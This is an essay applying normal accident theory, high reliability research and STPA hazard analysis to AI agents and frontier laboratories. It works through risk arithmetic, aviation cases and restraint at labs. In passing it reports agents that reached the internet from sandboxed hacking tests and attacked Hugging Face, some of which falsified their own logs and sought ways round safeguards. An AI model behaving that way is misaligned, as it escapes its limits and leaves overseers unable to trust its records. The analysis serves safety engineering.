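In general, if runs are independent, an accident is certain when their risks add up to infinity. It is not certain when the risks have a finite total and no single run is sure to fail. For example, risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on make an accident certain because their sum grows without limit, while risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not, because their sum never exceeds about 0.64.

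Nobody would use a system with a 1 in 2 chance of an accident on its first run, so we can start each series where the risk per run has fallen to one in a million. That is run 1,000,000 in the slower series and run 1,000 in the faster one. The table shows the chance of at least one accident from that run on.

| Risk per run, starting at one in a million | Next million runs | Next 10 million runs | Unlimited runs |
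|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 63% | Over 99.99% | 100% |
| Falls as 1/k | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Falls as 1/k² | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bottom row requires extremely fast learning, because the risk has to fall to a quarter of its starting level within 1,000 runs. In the middle row, the risk takes a million runs to halve. So an accident can remain avoidable forever in a system that is never perfectly safe, but only if people make the system safer much faster than they use it.

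### Starting again with each new model

AI companies may find it hard to keep the risk falling, because they release new models every few weeks, which changes the systems they have learned about. Downer notes that lessons from past failures become less relevant as a system changes. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, despite the advantages, because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how sheet metal ages and cracks. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was a "fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

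If each new model resets the risk to its starting level, the figures in the bottom row give each model a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing an accident. An accident is then certain if the company releases new models forever, though it would take 693 models for an accident to become more likely than not. The company can avoid that certainty only if each model starts out safer than the last by a large enough margin.

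New uses can have the same effect without a new model, because an agent's good record with a test database is weak evidence of how it will behave with a live one. Growth causes a different problem, because more runs mean more expected accidents even if each run is as safe as before. If a company halves the risk per run every year but triples the number of runs, it should expect 50% more accidents each year.

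However, some of what a company has learned usually still applies to a new model. If the ticket company restricts what its stored passwords can do, the restriction will still work with the new model. Better monitoring and quicker ways to stop a run should also keep working, although a more capable agent may find ways round them. Normal accident theory does not predict whether a company will learn faster than it changes its systems. Finding out would require measuring accident rates over several generations of models.

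### Does it matter if the wait is long?

Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) tried to reconcile Perrow's theory with research on high reliability organisations by considering how long accidents take to happen. Their argument, as Williams and Yampolskiy describe it, uses the Swiss cheese model, which represents layers of protection as slices of cheese with holes that move and change shape. Sooner or later the holes will line up, however many slices there are. But Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that this "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes", because the wait may be far longer than anyone expects to operate the system.

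This is a good reply for a single system. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year has only a 0.4 per cent chance of having one in forty years. The reply is weaker for a whole industry, since a hundred such plants have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one accident over the same forty years. It is weaker still for AI agents, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. The relevant period is how long people keep using agents of that kind, even though a single copy may finish its work in a few minutes.

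The risk may also rise while people wait. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes an incubation period before a disaster, when problems build up while people filter out warning signals or fail to recognise them. Snook, who studied the helicopter shootdown over Iraq, called a similar process practical drift, the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure". This drift may do no harm until an emergency or a special mission requires different groups to work closely together and they find they are no longer prepared to.

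Shrivastava and colleagues use drift to argue that each theory applies to a different period. Research on high reliability organisations explains the years when good habits limit drift and staff can still manage incidents. Perrow's theory explains what happens if drift has gone a long way and the system suddenly has to be tightly coupled again. At that point it becomes too complex for its operators to handle.

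This account is plausible, but it uses "coupling" differently from Perrow. Snook's uncoupling is a gap between what people do and what the rules require, whereas Perrow's loose coupling is slack that protects a system. Developers at the ticket company could drift from the rules while the system still had no slack. The rules might require them to delete any live password after a repair, and after a year of urgent repairs they might routinely skip this step, but the website would still use every change to the database immediately. In the earlier calculation, drift is the opposite of learning because it raises *p* from one run to the next.

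Perrow rejected the reconciliation. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* summarises his view that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been operating, and that research on high reliability cannot explain normal accidents. He was right that a system can have a normal accident when it is new. But even if the risk in a given year stays the same, a system is more likely to have had an accident the longer it operates. His claim about complexity also fits badly with his own afterword, which describes old refineries that had grown more complex.

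### When reasonable beliefs are wrong

Downer argues that there is another kind of unavoidable accident, the epistemic accident, which does not require tight coupling or an unlucky combination of faults. It happens because engineers relied on a belief that they had good reason to hold at the time but that turned out to be false.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot section of its fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and killed, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing had divided the metal skin into ten-inch panels bordered by straps, which should have stopped a tear from spreading. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to that length between inspections.

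They had tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin tore safely, as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected in an aircraft's life, without causing major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory. Flight 243's aircraft was nineteen years old, and salt water had got in where the metal sheets were badly bonded. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop.

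Perrow would have called this a component failure accident and therefore preventable. Downer disagrees, because no practical set of tests could have covered every combination of age, climate and manufacturing defect. The official investigators, however, criticised the airline's maintenance. Downer accepts that readers may prefer a more conventional explanation, but says his argument does not depend on this case. He reasons that if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, some reasonable beliefs will be false, and some of those will cause accidents.

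That is a strong argument that epistemic accidents exist, but it does not show how common they are. It also applies to them as a class, not to each one. The same is true of normal accidents, since a better relief valve would have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island but not others.

A specific normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, and it teaches engineers little because they already knew that parts such as valves can stick, but an epistemic accident is likely to recur until somebody corrects the false belief that caused it. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners crashed from the same kind of metal fatigue. Investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the square windows, and later aircraft had oval ones. The risk from false beliefs can therefore fall quickly if people find the cause and keep the design similar enough for the lesson to apply.

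Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative technology, which is a reason to expect them in AI. A test of an AI model, like the test of the fuselage, leaves out much of the world. OpenAI found, in preliminary results, that its models were far less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which suggests that a test in a single setting could be very misleading. Such gaps in testing could cause harm even in a loosely coupled system. If doctors relied for months on a model that gave bad advice about one rare condition, they would have plenty of time to stop using it but wouldn't know about the problem.

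A false belief about an AI system qualifies only if it was reasonable. Anthropic wrongly believed that its models had no internet access during their hacking tests, but it could have checked the connection beforehand. OpenAI's belief that its sandboxes isolated its agents may have been reasonable in early May, but not after the alert in June. Deciding what counts as reasonable is about as hard as deciding whether operators could have foreseen a normal accident. Downer also recognises that companies could use the idea to deny responsibility.

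### Some accident or a catastrophe?

Perrow's threshold for an accident is fairly low. OODA Loop's *AI Accidents Framework from the Georgetown University CSET* quotes his definition, which requires damage to a system to be reasonably substantial and to disrupt the system's output. Damage to a single part or unit is only an incident. If the ticket company's website charged customers for an afternoon without giving them tickets, that could count as an accident, but it would not be a catastrophe.

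It is much easier to justify calling smaller accidents inevitable. Bianchi and colleagues thought a normal accident involving AI was only a matter of time, but in the same essay they considered the AI systems of the day unlikely to cause severe destruction or death.

If AI systems had 100 accidents a year and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, accidents would be routine, but the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over ten years. If the chance per accident were one in a million, the ten-year chance would be only 0.1 per cent. Complexity and coupling affect the number of accidents. The share that become catastrophes also depends on what the systems can reach, such as a shop's database or a city's power supply, and this can change quickly as people connect AI to more equipment.

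That share is hard to estimate from a short record. Even if each of the 17 chemical releases compared with Bhopal had carried a 1 in 6 chance of killing thousands, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance that none did. AI's record is even shorter, and most of it comes from systems with less power to act than those now in use.

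## Can good organisation or safety engineering prevent such accidents?

Some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s American researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick began to study how these organisations do it. Their work on high reliability organisations became the main sociological alternative to Perrow's theory. The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues offer a second alternative. They think both groups of sociologists misunderstood what causes accidents.

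### Life on an aircraft carrier

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations at sea as closer to the "edge of the envelope" than anything else they had studied. Crews work in extreme conditions and have to balance safety against speed. The researchers wrote that Perrow's idea of "normal" accidents seemed "as well grounded in experience as in theory", which made the carriers' performance a puzzle.

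Rochlin and colleagues found that the crew of a Navy aircraft carrier adapted their daily work flexibly. The researchers had expected the crew to follow the rules strictly, because the Navy has a steep hierarchy and strong powers to enforce orders. Nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely, so the crew divided the work among small groups. At least three people shared control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops an aircraft as it lands.

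Later research summarised such findings as five habits, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described for AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). Staff study near misses, and treat a period without failures as a sign that they may not be looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations, so they recruit people with varied backgrounds and hold adversarial reviews. A small group always keeps track of the whole operation, and teams practise improvising responses to surprises. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt work, and the whole organisation hears about a problem in case the right expert works in an unexpected part of it.

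### Central and local at once

Perrow doubted that one organisation could give both its leaders and the people on the spot the control that each would need. Weick answered that a shared culture makes this possible, because people with the same training and priorities can respond to a crisis as their commanders would want without waiting for orders. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of an aircraft carrier, where the chain of command stays clear but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

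Leveson and colleagues reply that the sailor's decision is unusually easy. A junior sailor can call off a landing but cannot order one, and calling it off is almost always safe because there is little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and near misses of this kind have happened. The airport has to change its procedures or runways to prevent them, because even a pilot with better judgement can't see the whole airport.

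Some decisions about AI resemble the sailor's. An engineer at OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym tests in June with little disruption, even if they had misunderstood the alert. Other decisions are more like the pilot's. Stopping the ticket company's agent halfway through a database change could break the website, and cutting off a model that hospitals rely on could do much more harm. Letting anyone stop the work therefore suits internal tests better than public services, unless engineers have first built a safe way to stop those services.

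The safety frameworks that AI companies publish come close to reversing the carrier's rule. Carlucci and colleagues found that the frameworks specify who may temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but not who may cut it back. They acknowledge that companies may have given somebody that authority without publishing it. The authority would be useful only if staff knew about it before an emergency.

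### Skill, luck or easy conditions?

The American nuclear forces had military discipline and an obvious reason to avoid mistakes, so good organisation should have prevented normal accidents there if it could anywhere. Scott Sagan's 1993 book on those forces nevertheless documents a series of alarming near misses. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes a false alarm in 1979, when data from a training tape entered the missile warning computers at the same time as a momentary circuit failure at a ground station. The United States mistook this for a Soviet attack and took its first steps towards retaliation.

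Leveson and colleagues point out that people can read Sagan's near misses either way. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, which could mean that the country was lucky or that its defences worked. One way to decide would be to record what stopped each incident. A planned check that caught the error would support the high reliability researchers, while an incident that ended for an unplanned reason would support Perrow. The attack on Hugging Face would partly support each side. Staff there cut off the agents' access, but METR could not explain why many of the agents had already stopped.

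The researchers also chose organisations that already had good safety records. Their sample excluded organisations with the same habits but worse records, so the habits may not explain the success. The researchers also studied only parts of these organisations. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, notes that flight operations are only part of a carrier's work, which also includes navigation, weapons handling and feeding six thousand people.

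Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous organisation could arguably fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with one catastrophe a day would pass. Anthropic's hacking tests would also pass if each run counted as an opportunity, because only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in. Accidents per landing or per run are a better measure, and Dulac and colleagues say that aircraft carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

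Good habits can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and sank it. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a patient safety foundation, notes that the sonar operator and another technician had not questioned their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to. It says the submarine had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

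### Does a frontier laboratory meet the conditions?

Leveson and colleagues' main objection is that the organisations in these studies were not complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers can delay or divert planes, especially in peacetime, when the researchers visited. If this is right, the good safety records support Perrow, who expected loosely coupled systems to be safer.

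La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". They had time to learn it. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control had changed little in 30 years, and carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75. But Rochlin and colleagues called the carrier's environment the least stable they had studied. Both descriptions can be true, because the weather and the deck change by the hour while the crew still knows what the catapult will do.

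A frontier laboratory meets few of these conditions.

| Condition | Peacetime carriers and air traffic control | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Nearly complete | Incomplete, because models are opaque |
| Pace of change | A few major changes in decades | New models every few weeks |
| Main goal | Safety, or something that rarely conflicts with it | Capable models and products |
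| Money | Public funding, with no competitor to put them out of business | Investors and customers, who may leave |
| Freedom to wait | Can delay flights at little cost | Can delay tests and releases, sometimes at a high cost |

The conditions in the first two rows are the hardest to change because they come from the nature of the work. The last row is more encouraging, since Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began to review them, which suggests that a laboratory can wait when its leaders want it to. Laboratories could also report near misses and let any employee halt a test. Keeping a small group informed about the whole operation would be harder, because even METR's investigators had to use AI to read most of the records of the July attack.

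Dietterich proposed that people and AI systems should form a high-reliability organisation together whenever an error could be catastrophic. The AI systems would monitor for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects, and pass each problem to the person best able to deal with it. He also argued that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability.

Dietterich's example was face recognition. South Wales Police reported that in 15 uses at public events, the technology found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were false. He could imagine a police force handling this safely by having people check every alarm. But if the same software raised an alarm through an American officer's body camera during a confrontation with someone believed to be armed, there would be no slack,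 because the officer would have no time to check.

Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor the people they work with for overconfidence and complacency, and to halt operations if they detect either. OpenAI's agents would have been unsuitable for this role because some of them falsified their own logs. Still, letting an AI system halt operations is less dangerous than giving it most other powers, as long as stopping is safe.

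Applied strictly, Dietterich's rule about where to use AI would restrict the laboratories themselves. OpenAI could not follow what its agents were doing during ExploitGym, so by that rule it should not have run the tests in that form. This is close to Perrow's advice to restrict or abandon systems that people cannot run safely, except that Dietterich would allow a laboratory to resume once its organisation had improved.

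Improving an organisation's culture is slow work. Kroll and colleagues recommend many high reliability practices but warn that a company cannot install a culture the way it installs an operating system. For example, a company might appoint an official critic to question its safety claims, but experiments have found that devil's advocates have little effect when the rest of the team regards their objections as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation has to agree beforehand that certain objections will be decisive, so that staff do not have to win the same argument each time. This will be harder for a company facing a launch deadline than for a navy in peacetime.

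Leveson and colleagues found one organisation that clearly put safety first, the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme. It deals only with keeping water out of submarines and recovering if water gets in, which rarely conflicts with a submarine's mission. Leveson and colleagues report no loss through hull failure in 45 years. Kroll and colleagues count one loss among the submarines the programme covered, the *Scorpion*, which sank after the Navy had cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to return it to service sooner. An AI laboratory could copy the programme's narrow scope by choosing one hazard, such as a hacking test with a route to the open internet, and allowing no exceptions when guarding against it.

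### Reliable is not the same as safe

Dulac and colleagues call normal accident theory "unnecessarily pessimistic". They accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but say Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate parts that do not need to be connected, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right sockets. They can also prepare for an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

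The criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow also recommended simpler interactions and looser coupling. But he expected such a redesign to make systems much less efficient, whereas Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

Leveson and colleagues also say that Perrow's chart makes wrong predictions. It puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the dangerous corner, although both have had few accidents, and it puts mining in a safer position, although mining has had many accidents. Perrow could answer that most mining accidents are component failures, which his chart is not meant to predict. Leveson and colleagues are right, however, that a chart of complexity and coupling leaves out what the system could release. A factory that makes teddy bears could be as complex as one that makes toxic chemicals and be much safer.

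Their most important criticism is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts were reliable. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers had expected. The software treated these signals as a landing, as specified, and turned off the engines too early. A system can also be safe but unreliable. For example, an operator who breaks a bad rule to prevent an accident is unreliable by this definition.

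The distinction between reliability and safety is useful for AI. In Anthropic's hacking tests, a model that was worse at breaking into systems would have been less reliable but safer. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives an example from policing. Engineers can correct the bias in a program that predicts crime, but officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, and those arrests then become new training data.

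Kroll and colleagues extend this argument to alignment research, filters and benchmarks, which they say improve components without showing that the whole system is safe. They are right, but the components still need attention. A component that looks for ways round the other safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did, matters far more than a valve does.

### How a hazard analysis works

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has failed. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works backwards from the harm. The ticket company could have used it before giving its agent access to any database.

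| Step | Question | The ticket company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Which outcomes are unacceptable? | Customers pay but get no tickets |
| Hazards | Which states of the system could lead to them? | The live database does not match the code that the website is running |
| Control structure | Who controls what, and what information comes back? | The developer instructs the agent, the agent changes databases, and test results come back to both |
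| Unsafe control actions | Which actions could create the hazard? | The agent renames a column in the live database |
| Causal scenarios | Why might that happen? | The agent mistakes the live database for the test one |

In this method, a hazard is a state that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. Engineers focus on states they have some power to prevent. They look for unsafe control actions by considering each command in turn. Dobbe lists four kinds of error: giving an unsafe command, failing to give a necessary one, giving it at the wrong time, and applying it for too long or stopping too soon.

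Many causal scenarios involve a false picture of the system, which Leveson calls a flawed process model. At the ticket company, the agent, the developer and the engineer on duty each had one.

The company would then turn the hazard into a rule, such as "no agent may change the structure of the live database", and make somebody responsible for enforcing it, for example by restricting what each password allows. One rule can block many dangerous combinations of faults, which is a good answer to Perrow's point that nobody can list them all.

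Whether they can prevent such accidents depends on whether the safety rule is enforced. OpenAI already had the right rule, that its agents must not reach the internet, but its barrier had flaws. A hazard analysis would also have covered how anyone would know that the barrier had failed. Feedback about such failures can disappear with little notice. Dulac and colleagues describe a water contamination accident at Walkerton, Canada, that followed the closure of a government testing laboratory. The private companies that took over the testing were not required to report contamination to the relevant ministries. About 2,400 people fell ill and seven died.

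### Three methods tried on an AI laboratory

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to the coding agent of an imaginary frontier laboratory in June 2026. They listed six losses and eight hazards, one of which was that the safeguards might not match what the model could do. Their control structure contained an oversight team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's code. In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shut down the agent too late, after it had produced something harmful. This could happen if a warning arrived late or the company's decision procedure was slow.

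Events at OpenAI the following month fit this scenario fairly well, since staff took hours to begin stopping the test runs after the alert of 19 July. But many accidents involve someone acting too late, so the match is only weak evidence for the method.

The second method, STECA, checks a written plan for missing responsibilities and feedback. It produced about 50 findings from published safety frameworks and laws. For example, nobody was named as responsible for pausing a model or reporting incidents. The frameworks also described controls such as sandboxes and lists of permitted commands without naming anyone to keep the rules behind them up to date.

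The third method, FRAM, looks for ways in which ordinary variations can combine into something dangerous while every part works acceptably. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns:

- Staff gradually loosen several controls at once because the same pressures, such as tiresome false alarms, affect them all.
- A new model arrives, and the monitoring settings still suit the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent slowly become the standard for judging its later work.
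- Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code, and end up checking whether the code fits the explanation.

The methods did not show how likely any of the problems was, and Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank them without a company's internal data. Other analysts might have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it cannot deal with an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The control structure treated the coding agent as a single controller, so it left out messages among hundreds of agents, which were central to the attack on Hugging Face. Carlucci and colleagues were studying ordinary coding, not a hacking test, but a laboratory could easily make the same omission.

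Dobbe warns that it would be naive to expect these methods to transfer easily to AI, because the flexibility of AI systems makes good safety rules hard to write. He thinks trying to apply the methods could still help people recognise when they should not use AI at all. Leveson and colleagues have applied their approach to missile defence, drug safety and outpatient surgery. This work shows that engineers can use the approach on large systems, but it is weaker evidence that the approach reduces accidents.

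They modelled NASA's plans to return people to the Moon and found that trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because haste created more work to redo, and made the resulting design much less safe. This finding is relevant to laboratories that are rushing to develop AI.

### Mistakes made before anyone uses the system

Ding argues that applications of Perrow's theory and high reliability research to military software concentrate on what happens once people are using a system, when designers have already made most of the important choices. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90 per cent of safety decisions to the earliest stage of design.

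Contractors have often built American military software through a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build and test the product. Users may not see it until changes are too expensive. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The battery's software lost accuracy when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but had not made it a priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the system for so long.

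Ding's most detailed example is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The display did not show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings and do the arithmetic themselves during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this, and recalls screaming at his boss about it. The official report on the disaster mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

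Part of this case may support Perrow. According to one reconstruction, Aegis gave the airliner a new identification number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so crew members who asked about the old number would have heard about the wrong aircraft. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen this and added a warning. Perhaps they should have, but Perrow's point about hindsight applies here too.

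Ding compares these failures with planning software that the US Air Force used during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users, and when the number of flights overloaded the software, they made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that the evacuation lasted only 17 days. One success is also too little evidence to show how much this way of working reduces accidents.

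AI companies already release software often and hear from users quickly, so the waterfall process is not their main problem. But many causes of the attack on Hugging Face arose before the tests began, in OpenAI's choices about training, the shared package store and the tasks. Better-trained staff might have stopped the run in June, but different design choices might have made that unnecessary.

Anthropic's incidents fit Ding's account more closely. The accidents he describes often began with a gap between a contractor and the users of its product, like the misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

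## Is the theory fatalistic about AI?

Dulac and colleagues' complaint that Perrow was too pessimistic is one version of the wider charge that his theory is fatalistic. People who call it fatalistic can mean that nothing lowers the risk of accidents, that nobody is to blame for them, or that the public should resign itself to them. Each claim needs a separate answer.

### Can anything lower the risk?

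Perrow thought that good management could not prevent normal accidents, and that safety devices could cause them by making a system more complex. Maas ends his paper with the words "the error always gets through". The measures most likely to work, such as slower action and fewer connections, also make AI less useful, so a company that adopts them may lose customers to one that does not. In that case, people would never lower the risk even though they could.

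Even if an accident is certain given unlimited time, people can still change how often accidents happen and how much harm they do. If a company cuts its accidents from one a month to one every ten years, it should expect one in the next decade instead of 120. Perrow himself recommended simpler interactions and looser coupling. Maas also follows his claim that accidents are inevitable with a list of measures, although he calls them "largely speculative".

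Competition is a harder problem, but it comes from incentives, not from complexity or coupling. A rule that binds every company removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. For example, if every exchange has to halt trading in a falling share, none can win business by letting trading continue.

### Is nobody to blame?

Perrow wrote that the system, not the operators, caused the accident at Three Mile Island. He was defending four men in a control room, but a company's lawyers could similarly argue that nobody was negligent because nobody could have foreseen how the failures would combine.

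The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar complaint about the word "accident" in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where he objected to sorting the ways AI might destroy humanity into accidents and misuse. He argued that calling a harm an accident suggests nobody could have predicted it, when developers who cut corners should have known better and some certainly did. He also objected that "misuse" suggests a villain, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought it more likely that somewhat selfish people would accept some extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He called most of the risk "structural", like climate change.

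Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, had already described a case that fits these categories badly. AI might give a group of people what they want by using up future or distant resources that they do not own or care about. The people in that group have made no error and need not have wanted the harm.

Several people who replied to Krueger thought he had misread the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, which he thought was how industrial accidents usually happen. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah noted that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

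Replacing the word "accident" could also backfire. Rob Bensinger expected that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would think the warning was for somebody else, because they did not feel reckless. Another post, *Proposal*, recommends saying "accident risk" because the term helps newcomers understand that the danger does not depend on anyone intending harm.

Krueger accepted that Shah had a good point but still worried that people who think about accidents will ask developers to be more careful and overlook their incentives to be less careful. He said he objected mainly to the choice between two categories, not to either word. His critics were probably right about ordinary usage, but he was right that the two categories leave out the most likely causes of harm.

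Shah's doubt about "structural" applies to Perrow, who explained accidents by the structure of systems. But Perrow also held that people choose those structures. In *Normal Accidents* he argued that the underlying issue is power, because a few people can impose risks on many others for their own benefit. Babcock & Wilcox's choice of a tightly coupled reactor is an example. On this view, responsibility shifts from the operator to the executives and officials who decided to build and run the system in that form.

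In the Hugging Face case, this would shift attention from the on-call staff who let the tests continue in June to whoever decided to give impossible tasks to thousands of agents with hacking skills and a shared package store. Those people didn't need to foresee the attack, or the specific failure that allowed it, to be responsible for it.

The law can also make a company pay without proof that anyone was to blame. Suppose the ticket company's customers sue over the double charges. If they have to prove negligence, they must work out whether the developer, the colleague who left the password or the engineer on duty was careless. If the company is liable for any harm its agent does, they only have to prove their loss. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes a less strict approach, arguing for wider duties of care for frontier developers because a general-purpose model's abilities can be dangerous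 whatever its intended use. It also argues that thorough documentation would reduce responsible developers' legal exposure, which would give them a reason to keep good records.

Maas warned that a legal requirement to keep a human in the loop could backfire by providing an operator to blame. Responsibility can also be lost when several companies are involved. The Future Society reports that accountability for AI is split among the businesses that build, supply and use a system.

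### "Abandoning AI is not an option"

The argument for resignation is that AI is becoming complex and tightly coupled, that such systems eventually have serious accidents, and that nobody can stop AI, so the public must learn to live with the accidents.

Perrow's remedy for the most dangerous systems was to abandon them, and he thought the United States could do without nuclear power. Bianchi and colleagues accept his diagnosis but write that "Abandoning AI is not an option". They argue that AI is too entangled with future economic development to stop, and that people's hopes for a better future usually depend on better AI.

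These reasons suggest that giving up AI would be expensive, but not impossible. They are also much stronger for AI as a whole than for particular uses. Perrow judged nuclear power plants, not nuclear physics as a whole. His case against the plants depended partly on the spare capacity of other power stations, and the availability of substitutes also varies between uses of AI. The ticket company could easily have a person make changes to its live database, but a hospital that relies on a model to read scans may not have enough doctors to replace it.

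Perrow divided technologies into three groups, those to abandon, those to restrict and those to redesign. Bianchi and colleagues also leave out the second group. This makes the choice look starker than it was, because many serious proposals about AI are restrictions, such as keeping a model away from weapons or delaying its release.

People disagree about whether anyone could stop the most ambitious projects. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Byrnes doubted that the world could put off artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) forever. Krueger replied that countries would more easily agree never to build it than to build it only when it was safe. He did not explain why, but a complete ban would at least avoid arguments about what counts as safe.

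The fatalism therefore comes mostly from the added premise. Perrow was pessimistic about what managers could do with a dangerous system once it existed, but he thought society could decide not to have it. Anyone who accepts his view of managers but rejects his view of politics has little choice but resignation. Bianchi and colleagues don't go that far. They call for more and better regulation and say there is still time to understand the risks.

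### What would the remedies cost?

The theory leads to several practical measures, and all of them have a price.

| Measure | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer connections | A fault can reach fewer other parts | People have to move information and finish tasks by hand |
| Slower action | People have time to notice a fault and stop it | Work takes longer, and some uses depend on speed |
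| Diverse models | One fault does not affect every user at once | Companies have more models to buy, test and repair |
| Limits on autonomy | An agent cannot take certain steps alone | Staff spend time on approvals and may stop reading them |
| Incident sharing | One company's near miss can warn the others | Reports can reveal secrets, damage a reputation or attract lawsuits |
| Limits on catastrophic potential | The worst possible accident does less harm | Society gives up some valuable uses |

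Maas recommended versions of the first five. He wanted limits on autonomy and speed mainly where people use a system outside its intended environment. He also hoped diverse models would protect networks from flash crashes, although diversity did not prevent the 2010 crash.

The last measure comes from Perrow's concern with catastrophic potential. Unlike the others, it can reduce the harm even when every attempt to prevent the accident has failed. If the ticket company's agent can access the bookings for only one show, even its worst mistake affects only that show's audience.

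A limit on speed reduces the damage from a fault but also delays legitimate work. If a fault makes the agent issue 600 mistaken refunds an hour and an engineer needs half an hour to stop it, the company pays 300 refunds by mistake. With a cap of 20 an hour, it pays 10. But if a show is cancelled and 2,000 customers are owed refunds, the capped agent needs 100 hours to pay them. Somebody will want to lift the cap that day, and may forget to restore it.

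Incident sharing does not make any system simpler or slower. It is most useful for faults common to several companies, such as the hacking tests whose fictional targets shared names with real websites. Gailmard and colleagues propose collecting reports from users as well as developers, since many problems appear only after release. Perrow's point that warnings are always plentiful applies too, so a reporting system needs people who can find the important report as well as people willing to write it.

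### Restraint at the laboratories

OpenAI's conduct after the attack on Hugging Face tests the claim that nobody can stop. On 18 August 2026 the company said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) meant to prepare the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

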